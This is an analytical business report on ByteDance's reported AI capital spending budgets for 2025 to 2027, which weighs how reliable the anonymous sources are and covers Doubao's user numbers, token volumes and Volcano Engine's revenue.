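# ByteDance's AI spending: the bid to lead in China and compete with Amazon and Microsoft

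## ByteDance's business and how its spending is known

ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, was discussing capital spending of as much as $70 billion for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (27 May 2026). The company wanted to use the money to lead the AI market in China and challenge the top US companies abroad.

### The company and its income

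Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in 2012. Its first big success was Toutiao, a news app that used machine learning to pick articles for each reader when most rival apps relied on editors. ByteDance then applied the method to short video, launching Douyin in China in 2016 and TikTok for the rest of the world a year later. Contrary Research, an investment research group, puts Douyin's daily users at 766 million. TikTok has well over a billion monthly users. Liang replaced Zhang as chief executive in 2021, but by November 2026 Zhang was spending much of his time on the company's AI strategy, according to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

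ByteDance still earns its money mainly from businesses other than AI. In China, these are advertising, e-commerce and local services such as restaurant vouchers, the three pillars that 虎嗅's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026) describes. All three depend on attention. By the same article's count, ByteDance's apps account for 40% of the time that people in China spend in the country's 50 largest apps, against 29% for those of Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Advertisers pay to appear between the videos, and merchants sell goods inside them and in live broadcasts. TikTok is extending this model abroad with TikTok Shop.

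ByteDance's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, 29% more than in 2024. That figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a US technology news site. *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, by 董, relayed it to Chinese readers. Roughly 30% of the revenue came from outside China, up from 25% a year earlier, and TikTok earned most of that share.

A joint venture took over TikTok's American app in January 2026 under a US law that required ByteDance to sell it or face a ban. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, but accounts differ on how much it gave up. Contrary Research says ByteDance has a minority stake and no operational control. 董, following The Information, writes that ByteDance sold 80% of the unit responsible for US data security and kept the entity that earns the revenue. The research firm Sacra expects ByteDance to receive half or more of TikTok's US profit through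 its stake and licence fees for the recommendation algorithm.

ByteDance is a private company. According to Sacra, international investors own about 60% of it, founders and Chinese investors 20%, and employees the other 20%. Because it is private, ByteDance cannot raise cash by selling new shares to the public, as Alibaba and Tencent can (Gordon, 2025, *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S.*, in *Fortune*). It has to fund what it builds from profits, private investment and loans.

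### The AI units

ByteDance's Seed team builds its AI models. It has about 1,000 researchers and engineers under Wu Yonghui, whom Zhang hired from Google DeepMind in 2025, according to IT之家. They work on language models, image generation, video generation (with a model called Seedance) and robotics.

Most people in China know ByteDance's AI work through Doubao, a chatbot it launched in August 2023. Gordon ranked Doubao as the country's most used AI app at the end of 2025. ByteDance also uses the name "Doubao" for the family of models behind the app.

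Businesses use ByteDance's models through Volcano Engine, its cloud provider in China. A cloud provider rents out computing power, storage and, increasingly, AI models over the internet, so customers don't need their own machines. Amazon and Microsoft are the best-known examples. Outside China, ByteDance sells these services under the BytePlus brand. 董 notes that ByteDance is the only one of China's main model makers that keeps the great majority of its models closed. Corporate customers can't download those models and run them elsewhere, so they mostly have to use ByteDance's platform, which makes the cloud arm more important to ByteDance than it might be to a rival.

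### What capital spending buys

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, so it excludes salaries, electricity and advertising. For an AI company, capex goes mainly on data centres and the equipment inside them. Each server holds several AI chips that do many calculations at once, with fast memory beside them and network cables that let thousands of chips work as one machine. A data centre also needs transformers and backup power, as well as cooling, because the chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Higher prices can raise capex even if the company buys no more machines than it planned. One of the sources in Feng (2026), *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, gave more expensive memory chips as a reason for the increase in ByteDance's budget.

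The chips are used for both training and inference. In training, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or video and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is using the finished model to answer people's questions. A training run ends, though another usually follows, while demand for inference lasts as long as people keep asking questions and grows with every new user. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the infrastructure his company was building would serve both purposes, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). US export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced chips to China and certain other buyers, limit which chips a Chinese company can buy for either purpose.

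The industry measures inference in tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. In October 2025 a ByteDance executive said that its models were handling more than 30 trillion tokens a day, up from 12.7 trillion in March. Gordon, who reported those numbers, also gave the price of ByteDance's basic model as 2.6 yuan (37 cents) per million tokens. If ByteDance had sold all 30 trillion at that price, it would have taken in about $11 million a day, or $4 billion a year. The true figure must have been lower if that price was typical, since people using the free Doubao app paid nothing. Even $4 billion is small beside ByteDance's $200 billion of revenue.

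A capex figure also leaves out part of the cost of computing, because it usually excludes rent. ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, by an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and rents most of it from other operators, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). Capex does include the servers that ByteDance buys and installs in rented data centres.

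### How a purchase reaches profit

Accountants do not charge the price of a server against profit on the day the company pays for it. They spread the price over the years in which the server will be useful, and the yearly slice is called depreciation. Suppose an invented company earns $12 billion a year in cash before the cost of its servers. It buys $10 billion of servers every January and spreads each purchase evenly over five years. Leaving tax aside, its books look like this, in billions of dollars:

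| Year | Paid for servers | Depreciation | Profit | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

In the first year the company reports a profit of $10 billion but has only $2 billion of cash left. Each January's purchase adds another annual depreciation charge, and by the fifth year profit has also fallen to $2 billion. The last column shows free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, so it falls as soon as that spending rises. On the same five-year schedule, $70 billion of spending would use $70 billion of cash but add only $14 billion to a full year's costs. (Real schedules vary, and buildings last far longer than chips.) A company can therefore look very profitable at the start of a spending surge, and its first-year profits are a poor guide to whether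 it can afford to continue.

### Where the figures come from

Tencent publishes quarterly accounts, and its managers take questions about its spending. On the November 2026 call, James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, told analysts that payments had been abnormally high in the second and third quarters, partly because Tencent was paying suppliers in advance, and that they would stay near their peak through 2027. ByteDance publishes no such accounts. Nearly every number about its finances comes from anonymous sources, most often speaking to Bloomberg, the *Financial Times*, Reuters, the *South China Morning Post* or The Information. These outlets have good sources and reputations to protect, but readers cannot tell which documents the sources had seen, how recent those documents were, or what the sources stood to gain by talking.

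ByteDance seldom helps outsiders establish what it spends. In January 2025 Reuters reported that the company had set aside more than $20 billion for capital spending that year. ByteDance called the report "incorrect", which could mean that the sum was too high, too low or wrong in some detail. Bloomberg later put 2025 spending at around $25 billion, according to Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*, so the denial did not mean that the real number was small. ByteDance is nearly as quiet about its technology. Zhu Wenjia, a manager responsible for refining its models after their initial training, talked about that work at a scholarship ceremony, and *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) treated the talk as news because the company so rarely discusses such details.

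The weakness is clearest in the figures for 2025 profit. Bloomberg's sources put it at roughly $50 billion, and The Information's at $42 billion, a rise of 27%. In April 2026 Chinese media reported that profit had fallen by more than 70%, which would leave less than $10 billion, based on the $33 billion that Gordon gives for 2024. Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, replied under his own name, as reported in The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. Li wrote that the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards and reflected changes in the cost of preferred stock and options as well as new investment, and that profit had grown without those changes. Such items can be huge at a private company. Under those standards, a firm often has to record its investors' preferred shares as a debt. When the firm becomes more valuable,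 the debt grows and the increase counts as a loss, even though no cash has left the firm.

Li's explanation is plausible and largely reconciles the 70% fall with the other two figures. Li also conceded that operating margins slipped in the second half of 2025, as Douyin's e-commerce slowed and spending on new businesses rose. No public information explains the $8 billion difference between Bloomberg's figure and The Information's, which may be based on different measures of profit. The difference is awkward but not decisive for assessing the spending plan, since $70 billion is more than either figure.

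Coverage of the same April report shows why each article can't be counted as a separate source. Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* attributed the report to one person familiar with the matter. Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026) cited Chinese media reports, while Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) said ByteDance had disclosed the data itself. In September, The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* relied on three people for the results of early 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) repeated the figures, and 虎嗅 mixed them with its writer's own estimates of how fast each business was growing, so the reported results in all three articles rest on the word of the same three people.

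The revenue figures are more reliable than the profit figures because they don't contradict one another. Gordon gives revenue of $155 billion for 2024, almost $40 billion of it from abroad. According to the April reports, domestic revenue grew by nearly 20% in 2025 and overseas revenue by nearly 50%. Applying those rates gives a total of about $198 billion, with 30% earned abroad, which almost exactly matches what The Information's sources said. This agreement would be weaker evidence if all the reports relied on the same people.

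The reported figures for capital spending also differ in how settled they are. On 9 May 2026 two people told Feng that ByteDance planned to spend more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) during the year, up from 160 billion in a preliminary plan. That is a budget, which managers can raise, cut or fail to spend if chips do not arrive. Bloomberg's $70 billion, reported less than three weeks later, was the top of a range still under discussion. A summary on the investing site Rallies, *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, adds that the figures were preliminary and subject to review each quarter. Only the $25 billion for 2025 describes money already spent, and even that rests on unnamed sources. These distinctions are quickly lost when the figures are repeated. Bloomberg's headline had ByteDance weighing "as much as" $70 billion, while in Asia Tech Review's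 the company "hikes its AI spending to $70 billion".

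## The budget, January 2025 to May 2026

Between January 2025 and May 2026, news outlets reported four budgets for ByteDance's capital spending, each larger than the one before. The first was for 2025 and the other three for 2026. The last increase, from $30 billion to as much as $70 billion within three weeks, was by far the largest.

### From 150 billion yuan to 200 billion

In 2024, ByteDance invested an estimated 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) in technologies "including" AI, nearly as much as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. 钛媒体's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, from September 2026, describes the same 80 billion yuan as spending on AI alone. Reporters often fail to separate AI spending from broader investment, which matters for the later figures.

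In January 2025 two people briefed on ByteDance's plans told Reuters that the company had earmarked more than 150 billion yuan for the year, much of it for AI. ByteDance called the report "incorrect". According to the story, which The Standard (2025) carried in Hong Kong, ByteDance planned to spend about half of the money abroad, mainly on data centres and networking equipment. No similar breakdown by region seems to have been published for 2026. The sources expected Nvidia and two Chinese chipmakers, Huawei and Cambricon, to benefit most. Reuters wrote that the spending would help ByteDance defend its lead in AI at home and strengthen its AI products abroad, so the two goals in Bloomberg's report of May 2026 were not entirely new.

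Two days before the Reuters story, the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance planned to spend $12 billion on AI infrastructure. At the time, 150 billion yuan was worth about $20.6 billion, so the two reports are consistent if AI infrastructure made up a little under 60% of ByteDance's whole capital budget. However, the sources may have had different information.

The first figure for 2026 came out in late December 2025, again in the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025), two people familiar with the plans said ByteDance expected to spend 160 billion yuan, up from about 150 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. That is an increase of only about 7%. Reuters described the plans as "preliminary" in *ByteDance plans to spend $23b towards AI infrastructure in 2026* and could not immediately verify them.

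ByteDance had set aside about 85 billion of the 160 billion yuan for AI processors. This was the least certain part of the budget, because it depended on decisions by the US and Chinese governments. President Trump had said that the US would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip from the previous generation, to China, but China's government had not yet allowed Chinese companies to buy it. SiliconANGLE wrote that ByteDance might spend more on processors if it could get Nvidia's chips, and that otherwise it expected to lease more data centres abroad that already had advanced chips. Capital spending usually excludes rent, so a shortage of chips could hold it down while ByteDance's total bill for computing kept rising.

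By 9 May 2026 the budget had grown to more than 200 billion yuan, at least 25% above the preliminary plan. According to Feng in the *South China Morning Post*, ByteDance was also giving domestic chips a larger share of the money, partly to reduce its exposure to US policy and partly because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese semiconductors. Beijing had still not approved imports of the H200, so easier access to Nvidia's chips can't explain the increase.

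One of Feng's two sources attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and to the rising cost of memory chips, without saying how much each contributed. A doubling of memory prices since December would account for the whole 40 billion yuan increase only if ByteDance had originally planned to spend 40 billion yuan, a quarter of the budget, on memory. That is a high share, given that the budget also had to cover processors, networks, buildings and power equipment, so ByteDance was probably buying more machines as well. But the budget still grew more than the computing power it could buy, perhaps by a lot.

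### Bloomberg's report of 27 May 2026

Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was "considering" more than doubling its capital spending from the previous year, and was discussing spending as much as $70 billion in 2026 on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Asia Tech Review gave the range as 400 billion to 500 billion yuan ($59 billion to $74 billion). The top of that range is slightly above Bloomberg's figure, presumably because of rounding or a different exchange rate.

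It isn't obvious when ByteDance would have achieved either of the plan's two goals, leading in China and challenging the top US companies abroad. A company could have the most chatbot users in China and still trail in cloud revenue or model quality. The second goal is even vaguer, since ByteDance could challenge the US companies with quite a small share of foreign markets. The goals also call for different investments. A chatbot for Chinese users needs computing power that the company can use legally and cheaply in China, while a cloud provider competing with Amazon or Microsoft needs data centres near its foreign customers and chips good enough to attract them.

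ByteDance planned to pay for much of the increase from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. All of that profit would cover only about 70% of a $70 billion budget, and some of the cash was already spent. ByteDance had put around $25 billion into capital investment during 2025, most of which would reduce profit only in later years, through depreciation. New earnings would help fill the gap, and The Information later put profit for the first half of 2026 at $20 billion.

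Bloomberg also reported that spending might rise to $100 billion in 2027. This figure was more tentative than the one for 2026. ByteDance had discussed it as a possibility if the economy and its business held up, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Bloomberg story. Quarterly reviews would let the company drop the larger figure long before spending the money.

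### The budgets in one currency

Some of these reports used yuan and others dollars, and the exchange rate changed over the period. The conversions in the original stories imply that a dollar was worth about 7.3 yuan in January 2025, 7.04 in December 2025 and 6.78 in late May 2026. Because the yuan rose, ByteDance's budget grew by roughly 45% in dollars between January 2025 and 9 May 2026, compared with a third in yuan.

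All dollar figures in the table below use the late May rate of 6.78 yuan to the dollar, so those for the older budgets are higher than in the news stories.

| Reported | Spending year | Figure as reported | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2025, budget | Over 150 billion yuan | 150 | 22.1 |
| December 2025 | 2026, preliminary plan | 160 billion yuan | 160 | 23.6 |
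| 9 May 2026 | 2026, budget | More than 200 billion yuan | 200 | 29.5 |
| 27 May 2026 | 2025, money spent | About $25 billion | 170 | 25.0 |
| 27 May 2026 | 2026, under discussion | As much as $70 billion | 475 | 70.0 |
| 27 May 2026 | 2027, possible | $100 billion | 678 | 100.0 |

The figure for 2026 rose 2.4-fold in 18 days, from 200 billion yuan to 475 billion. Even the bottom of Bloomberg's range, 400 billion, is double the earlier budget. The budget had grown by only 40 billion over the previous four and a half months.

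The figures for 2025 don't quite match either. Bloomberg's $25 billion was about 176 billion yuan at the exchange rate of December 2025, but the *Financial Times* had put the year's spending at about 150 billion. Unless at least one figure was wrong, the lower one must have left something out, most likely capital spending unrelated to AI. The preliminary budget of 160 billion for 2026 probably left it out too, since otherwise ByteDance would have been planning to cut its spending in the middle of an AI boom.

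### Why the figure more than doubled

Memory prices can't explain much of the difference between the two May reports. They would have had to rise enormously in under three weeks, since Feng's figure already allowed for the increase up to 9 May. The budget's whole rise since December is also too large for memory prices to explain. The preliminary plan set aside 85 billion yuan for processors, which left 75 billion for everything else. Even if ByteDance had meant to spend all of that on memory, the price would have had to increase more than fivefold to push the total from 160 billion yuan to 475 billion.

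New projects abroad are a better explanation for the increase, but still a weak one. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* reports the $30 billion budget alongside a $25 billion data-centre project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. If neither project was in the budget and ByteDance meant to pay for both in full during 2026, the total would be about $56 billion, still short of $70 billion. Both assumptions are generous. The Thai project was already public when The Decoder wrote about the smaller budget, so that budget may already have included it, and companies usually build data-centre projects of this size over several years. Foreign expansion may well have pushed up the plan, since challenging US companies abroad was one of its two purposes, but no source attributes the increase to the Thai project.

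Bloomberg reported around the same time that ByteDance had also agreed to develop custom chips with Qualcomm, a US chip designer. Orders for those chips could have added to the budget, but nobody has published a price or said how much ByteDance would pay in 2026.

Alternatively, Feng's sources may have counted only AI spending while Bloomberg's counted everything. Feng called the 160 billion yuan plan AI capex and the 200 billion yuan budget capital expenditure, but compared them directly, so it's unclear what the larger figure covers. The 2025 figures give a rough idea of how much the definition could matter. Bloomberg's total for that year was about 17% higher than the *Financial Times* figure for AI infrastructure, and adding 17% to the budget of 9 May brings it to about $35 billion. The two reports from January 2025 suggest a bigger effect, because the $12 billion for AI infrastructure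 was less than 60% of the whole budget that Reuters reported. At that ratio, $30 billion of AI spending would imply a total of about $50 billion, still $20 billion below Bloomberg's figure. Bloomberg also said the money was for data centres and other AI infrastructure, so the $70 billion is unlikely to include much other spending.

A better explanation is that Feng's figure was the minimum for an existing budget, while Bloomberg's was the maximum for one still under discussion. A budget of $60 billion would fit both descriptions, although few people who knew of it would call it "more than 200 billion yuan". More likely, the sources knew about different stages of the same process. Managers may have approved about 200 billion yuan and then begun to discuss a much larger sum, perhaps for one of their quarterly reviews. Feng's sources may also have been out of date, or further from the discussions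 than Bloomberg's.

If this is right, the $30 billion was the firmer number in May, and the $70 billion indicated how much ByteDance was willing to spend. In that case, the company had not added $40 billion to its budget in 18 days.

### Two mistaken versions of the $70 billion

Citing Bloomberg's sources, Simonetta reported in *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*, published in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, that ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion between 2026 and 2027. Simonetta probably combined the figures for two separate years, although $35 billion a year would nearly reconcile the two May reports. Bloomberg itself reported that the company was discussing that sum for "this year" and that spending would more than double from the 2025 level. $35 billion would be only 40% more than the $25 billion for 2025. A two-year total of $70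 billion would also leave no room for a possible $100 billion in 2027.

A figure of $89 billion has also circulated. It is almost certainly the same US$70 billion in Singapore dollars, which Singapore's newspapers often write with a plain dollar sign. 凤凰网's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) converts ByteDance's US$29.6 billion loan to S$37.6 billion, a rate of 1.27. At that rate, US$70 billion is S$88.9 billion.

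### What became of the plan after May

Later reports repeated the $70 billion figure but did little to confirm it. In August 2026, according to 凤凰网, Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance was still considering the increase, and the article about the loan in September used similar language. By November, IT之家's summary of another Bloomberg story described an investment of up to $70 billion as a core part of ByteDance's plan to regain its advantage in AI. That sounds more settled, but the summary still said "up to", none of these articles cited a new decision about the budget, and news agencies often reuse background sentences from earlier stories.

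No report published by early December 2026 seems to give the amount that ByteDance had actually spent during the year. Outside surveys are little help. The research firm Rhodium Group expected 13 Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*, but it studied only listed companies and so left out ByteDance. (At $70 billion, ByteDance alone would spend about half as much as all 13.)

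The final total may fall short of $70 billion. If ByteDance spent at the pace of a $30 billion budget until the end of May, it would have spent about $12.5 billion by then. To reach $70 billion, it would have had to spend more than $8 billion a month for the rest of the year, over three times its earlier pace. It could have managed part of that by paying suppliers in advance, as Tencent did in the same months. A company can order many servers quickly, but it needs much longer to prepare buildings and electricity for them. ByteDance could have spent faster in the first five months, which would make the required increase smaller.

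The budget for 2027 is even less certain. ByteDance has discussed the $100 billion figure, but there is no sign that managers have approved it, though they appear to have been working on the details. On 3 December 2026, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that ByteDance was moving part of its planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to its own processors and those of Chinese suppliers, after the US tightened its restrictions. The companies had not settled the amounts. Reuters reported that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips, but gave no figure for ByteDance. Chinese chip production is also limited, so ByteDance may not be able to spend all the money it moves.

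## Leading in China, August 2023 to autumn 2026

ByteDance already had the most users in China's AI market when Bloomberg reported its spending plan in May 2026. Doubao had 382 million monthly active users that month, more than twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen, the second most popular chatbot. ByteDance's lead was much less clear in cloud computing and language model quality, and Doubao earned almost nothing.

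### Doubao's users

When ByteDance launched Doubao in August 2023, Baidu's Ernie Bot was ahead, but before the end of the year more people were downloading Doubao. According to Fortune (2024), iPhone users in China downloaded Doubao almost 9 million times in the year to April 2024, compared with 8 million for Ernie Bot, and more than 4 million used Doubao each month. Those estimates, from the research firm Sensor Tower, exclude Android phones, which are far more common in China.

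DeepSeek, a small research lab, became a more serious rival in January 2025 with a model that matched ChatGPT. Chow reports in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app* that DeepSeek's app was losing users by August, while Doubao had 157 million users, 6.6% more than in July.

Chow's figures came from QuestMobile, a Chinese data firm that publishes the most widely quoted estimates. It counts anyone who opens an app at least once in a month, so a person who asks one question counts the same as one who talks to Doubao all day. The table gives monthly users in millions. The news site Parameter and Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026) reported the last two figures for 2025. The 2026 figures come from 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026), TechNode and 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026).

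| Month | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 157 | | |
| September 2025 | 172 | | |
| December 2025 | 227 | | |
| March 2026 | 345 | 166 | 127 |
| May 2026 | 382 | 167 | 130 |
| September 2026 | 419 | 158 | 123 |

In September 2026, 546 million people used at least one "AI-native" app (one built around AI from the start), and about 77% of them opened Doubao. The share was the same in May, so Doubao's growth over the summer came from a growing market. The three apps' totals add up to 700 million, so many people used more than one chatbot.

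QuestMobile's count leaves out AI features inside other apps, and 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026) notes that it also excludes the assistants that phone makers install. In September 2025, 287 million people used standalone AI apps, while 706 million used AI inside other apps, according to the newsletter asiabits. The count therefore misses people who use ByteDance's models in Douyin and people who come across Baidu's AI while searching the web, so it may make Baidu look weaker than it is.

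Another data firm, Xsignal, also counts visits to each chatbot's website. 杜 and 罗 (2026) used its figures in *AI App半年考* to compare the main chatbots over the first half of 2026. Doubao had 528 million users in June, Qwen a little over 200 million and DeepSeek 165 million. Tencent's Yuanbao had 79 million, and Baidu's Ernie had between 10 million and 100 million. QuestMobile counted about 396 million Doubao users that month. Xsignal may count twice anyone who uses both the app and the website, which would explain part of the difference. But both firms rank the top three in the same order, and by both counts Doubao had more than twice as many users as Qwen.

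### How ByteDance won them

ByteDance could promote Doubao to Douyin's users, who numbered 1.03 billion a month by September 2026. Caixin describes this as a way to gain new users more cheaply than its rivals could. In 2025 Doubao spent less on advertising than Yuanbao, Qwen and Afu (a health app from Alibaba's affiliate Ant), the three Chinese AI apps with the largest advertising budgets. Tencent had spent nearly 6 billion yuan ($840 million) on advertisements for Yuanbao by July of that year, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*. The advertisements put Yuanbao at the top of China's free download charts, but only briefly.

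The comparison makes ByteDance look slightly better than it should, because estimates of its advertising may leave out the income it loses when it gives Doubao space on Douyin that an advertiser would have paid for.

Tencent had more traffic than ByteDance, so traffic alone can't explain Doubao's lead. WeChat had 1.15 billion monthly users in the first half of 2026, and Tencent used it heavily to promote Yuanbao. But Doubao was better at getting people to come back. In September 2026 its average user opened it 72 times, compared with 38.7 for Yuanbao, 26.2 for Kimi (a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot AI), and fewer than 20 for Qwen and Ernie, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

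Caixin attributes Doubao's popularity to its voice and video features and its support for Chinese dialects, which make it easier to use for people who dislike typing or speak little Mandarin. It also describes ByteDance's unusual practice of designing products before its models could run them well, expecting the models to improve. By December 2025 Doubao had passed 100 million daily users, which JPMorgan analysts took as a sign that chatbots had become good enough for the mass market.

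### The campaigns of 2026

Rivals tried hardest to catch up during the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 4.5 billion yuan on cash subsidies for users of their AI apps. According to Caixin, ByteDance paid 1 billion yuan to be the only AI cloud partner of the Spring Festival Gala, a television show that much of the country watches. Doubao won the contest, with more than 100 million users a day over the holiday, according to Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026).

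The contest was closer by monthly users. Xsignal's figures show Qwen growing from 72 million users in January to 322 million in February, nearly as many as Doubao had in January. Most of the newcomers soon left, and Qwen fell to between 170 million and 190 million users before recovering in June. Alibaba still gained from its spending, since Qwen ended the half-year with almost three times as many users as it started with. Tencent's Yuanbao did worse, losing nearly 40% of its February users by June.

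Qwen was the fastest-growing of the large apps in early 2026 (Zhu, 2026, *China's AI app market*), but its growth then fell behind Doubao's. According to QuestMobile, Doubao had 2.1 times as many users as Qwen in March and 2.7 times as many in September. In April, Qwen replaced Doubao as the most talked-about Chinese chatbot, a position Doubao had held for nine months, but this had no visible effect on Doubao's user numbers.

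Usage per person is less encouraging for ByteDance. Between June and September 2026, the average Doubao user's visits fell by 6.1% and time spent fell by 7.8%, to 132.5 minutes a month. Both measures rose for DeepSeek, which slightly overtook Doubao on time spent, at 136.7 minutes. The number of Doubao users grew by only about 6% over those months, so the total time people spent in the app probably fell slightly too. New users are often less keen than early ones, which may explain part of the fall in Doubao's averages, but probably not all of it. The summer school holidays may also have distorted the comparison.

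Doubao also started late in office work. In October, Alibaba's Qwen Office had 46.7 million monthly users, Tencent's WorkBuddy 36.7 million and Doubao Work 19.3 million, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). The ranking may not last. Doubao Work had been on sale for only about two months. QuestMobile had counted 7.9 million monthly users for Qwen Office a month earlier, so either Alibaba had run an extraordinary promotion or the count had changed. In mid-November ByteDance said Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users, according to 吕 (2026), in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*.

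### From users to computing demand

ByteDance's models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024, when the company first released the Doubao models to businesses, and 180 trillion a day in June 2026. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, gave both figures at a company event, according to 李 (2026), *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. Daily volume had been about 30 trillion tokens in September 2025, so it grew sixfold in nine months, while Doubao's monthly users grew only 2.3-fold.

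Ordinary chatting accounts for few of these tokens. More than 200 million people used Doubao each day in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). Divided among 200 million people, 180 trillion tokens a day is 900,000 each, as much text as several novels, yet the average monthly user spends less than five minutes a day in the app.

The result is so high partly because the 180 trillion tokens cover every use of the models, including use by Volcano Engine's business customers. But these customers seem to account for only a small part of the total. The research firm IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in 2025, and Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of them, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Volcano Engine therefore averaged 2.6 trillion a day, a small fraction of ByteDance's own total that year. In the first half of 2026,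 IDC counted 2,858 trillion tokens for all providers together, or about 16 trillion a day.

IDC presumably leaves out the tokens that ByteDance uses in its own products. If so, roughly nine-tenths of the 180 trillion came from Doubao, AI features in Douyin and other apps, and tools for ByteDance's own staff. ByteDance hasn't published a breakdown, so outsiders can't calculate how many tokens it takes to serve a Doubao user.

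Models also process much more than their users read. Each time someone adds a question to a conversation, the model processes the earlier messages again, along with hidden instructions and any web pages or pictures it has looked up.

Agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, multiply this effect. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to its record of the work. If it reads the whole record at every step, it reads 2.7 million tokens in all, while a short chat answer might need 1,000. Volcano Engine charges 6 yuan per million tokens for text that Doubao 2.1 Pro, its main language model since June 2026, reads for the first time. It charges 1.2 yuan for text that its computers have already processed and stored. The reading would therefore cost a little under 4 yuan, and about 16 yuan without the discount.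 (Text that the model writes costs 30 yuan per million tokens.)

One developer used Doubao 2.1 Pro to run more than 500 agents at once, which built a 3D city of over 100 buildings. In another case, the model worked on a chip design for nearly 18 hours, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. ByteDance has also brought agents to ordinary users through a "task mode" in the Doubao app.

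Generating video also takes a lot of computing power. Seedance 2.0, the video model that ByteDance released in February 2026, uses about 309,000 tokens to make a 15-second clip at a modest resolution. Volcano Engine charges 46 yuan per million tokens, or about 14 yuan a clip, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*. When the model came out, ByteDance didn't have enough chips to meet demand. A games company complained that even with a 499-yuan monthly membership, it often waited over three hours for a video.

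### Volcano Engine's sales

Volcano Engine's strongest business is selling access to AI models by the token, known as model-as-a-service (MaaS). It earned only about 1.5 billion yuan from this in 2025. It set a MaaS revenue target of 10 billion yuan for 2026, raised it to 15 billion in April (ITBear, *火山引擎MaaS年营收目标调高至150亿元*, 2026), and had raised it again by the end of October.

Much of this growth came from Seedance, which was bringing in more than 1 billion yuan a month by June, according to 王's *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*. The most important customers were makers of short dramas, the cheap serials that people in China watch on their phones. They use Seedance for scenery, transitions and shots that don't show an actor's lips up close, which saves money on locations and crews. The number of videos customers generate is more than twice as high on weekdays as at weekends, Tan told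 the Chinese business site 36氪 in *专访火山引擎谭待* (2026). People used earlier video models most at weekends, for fun.

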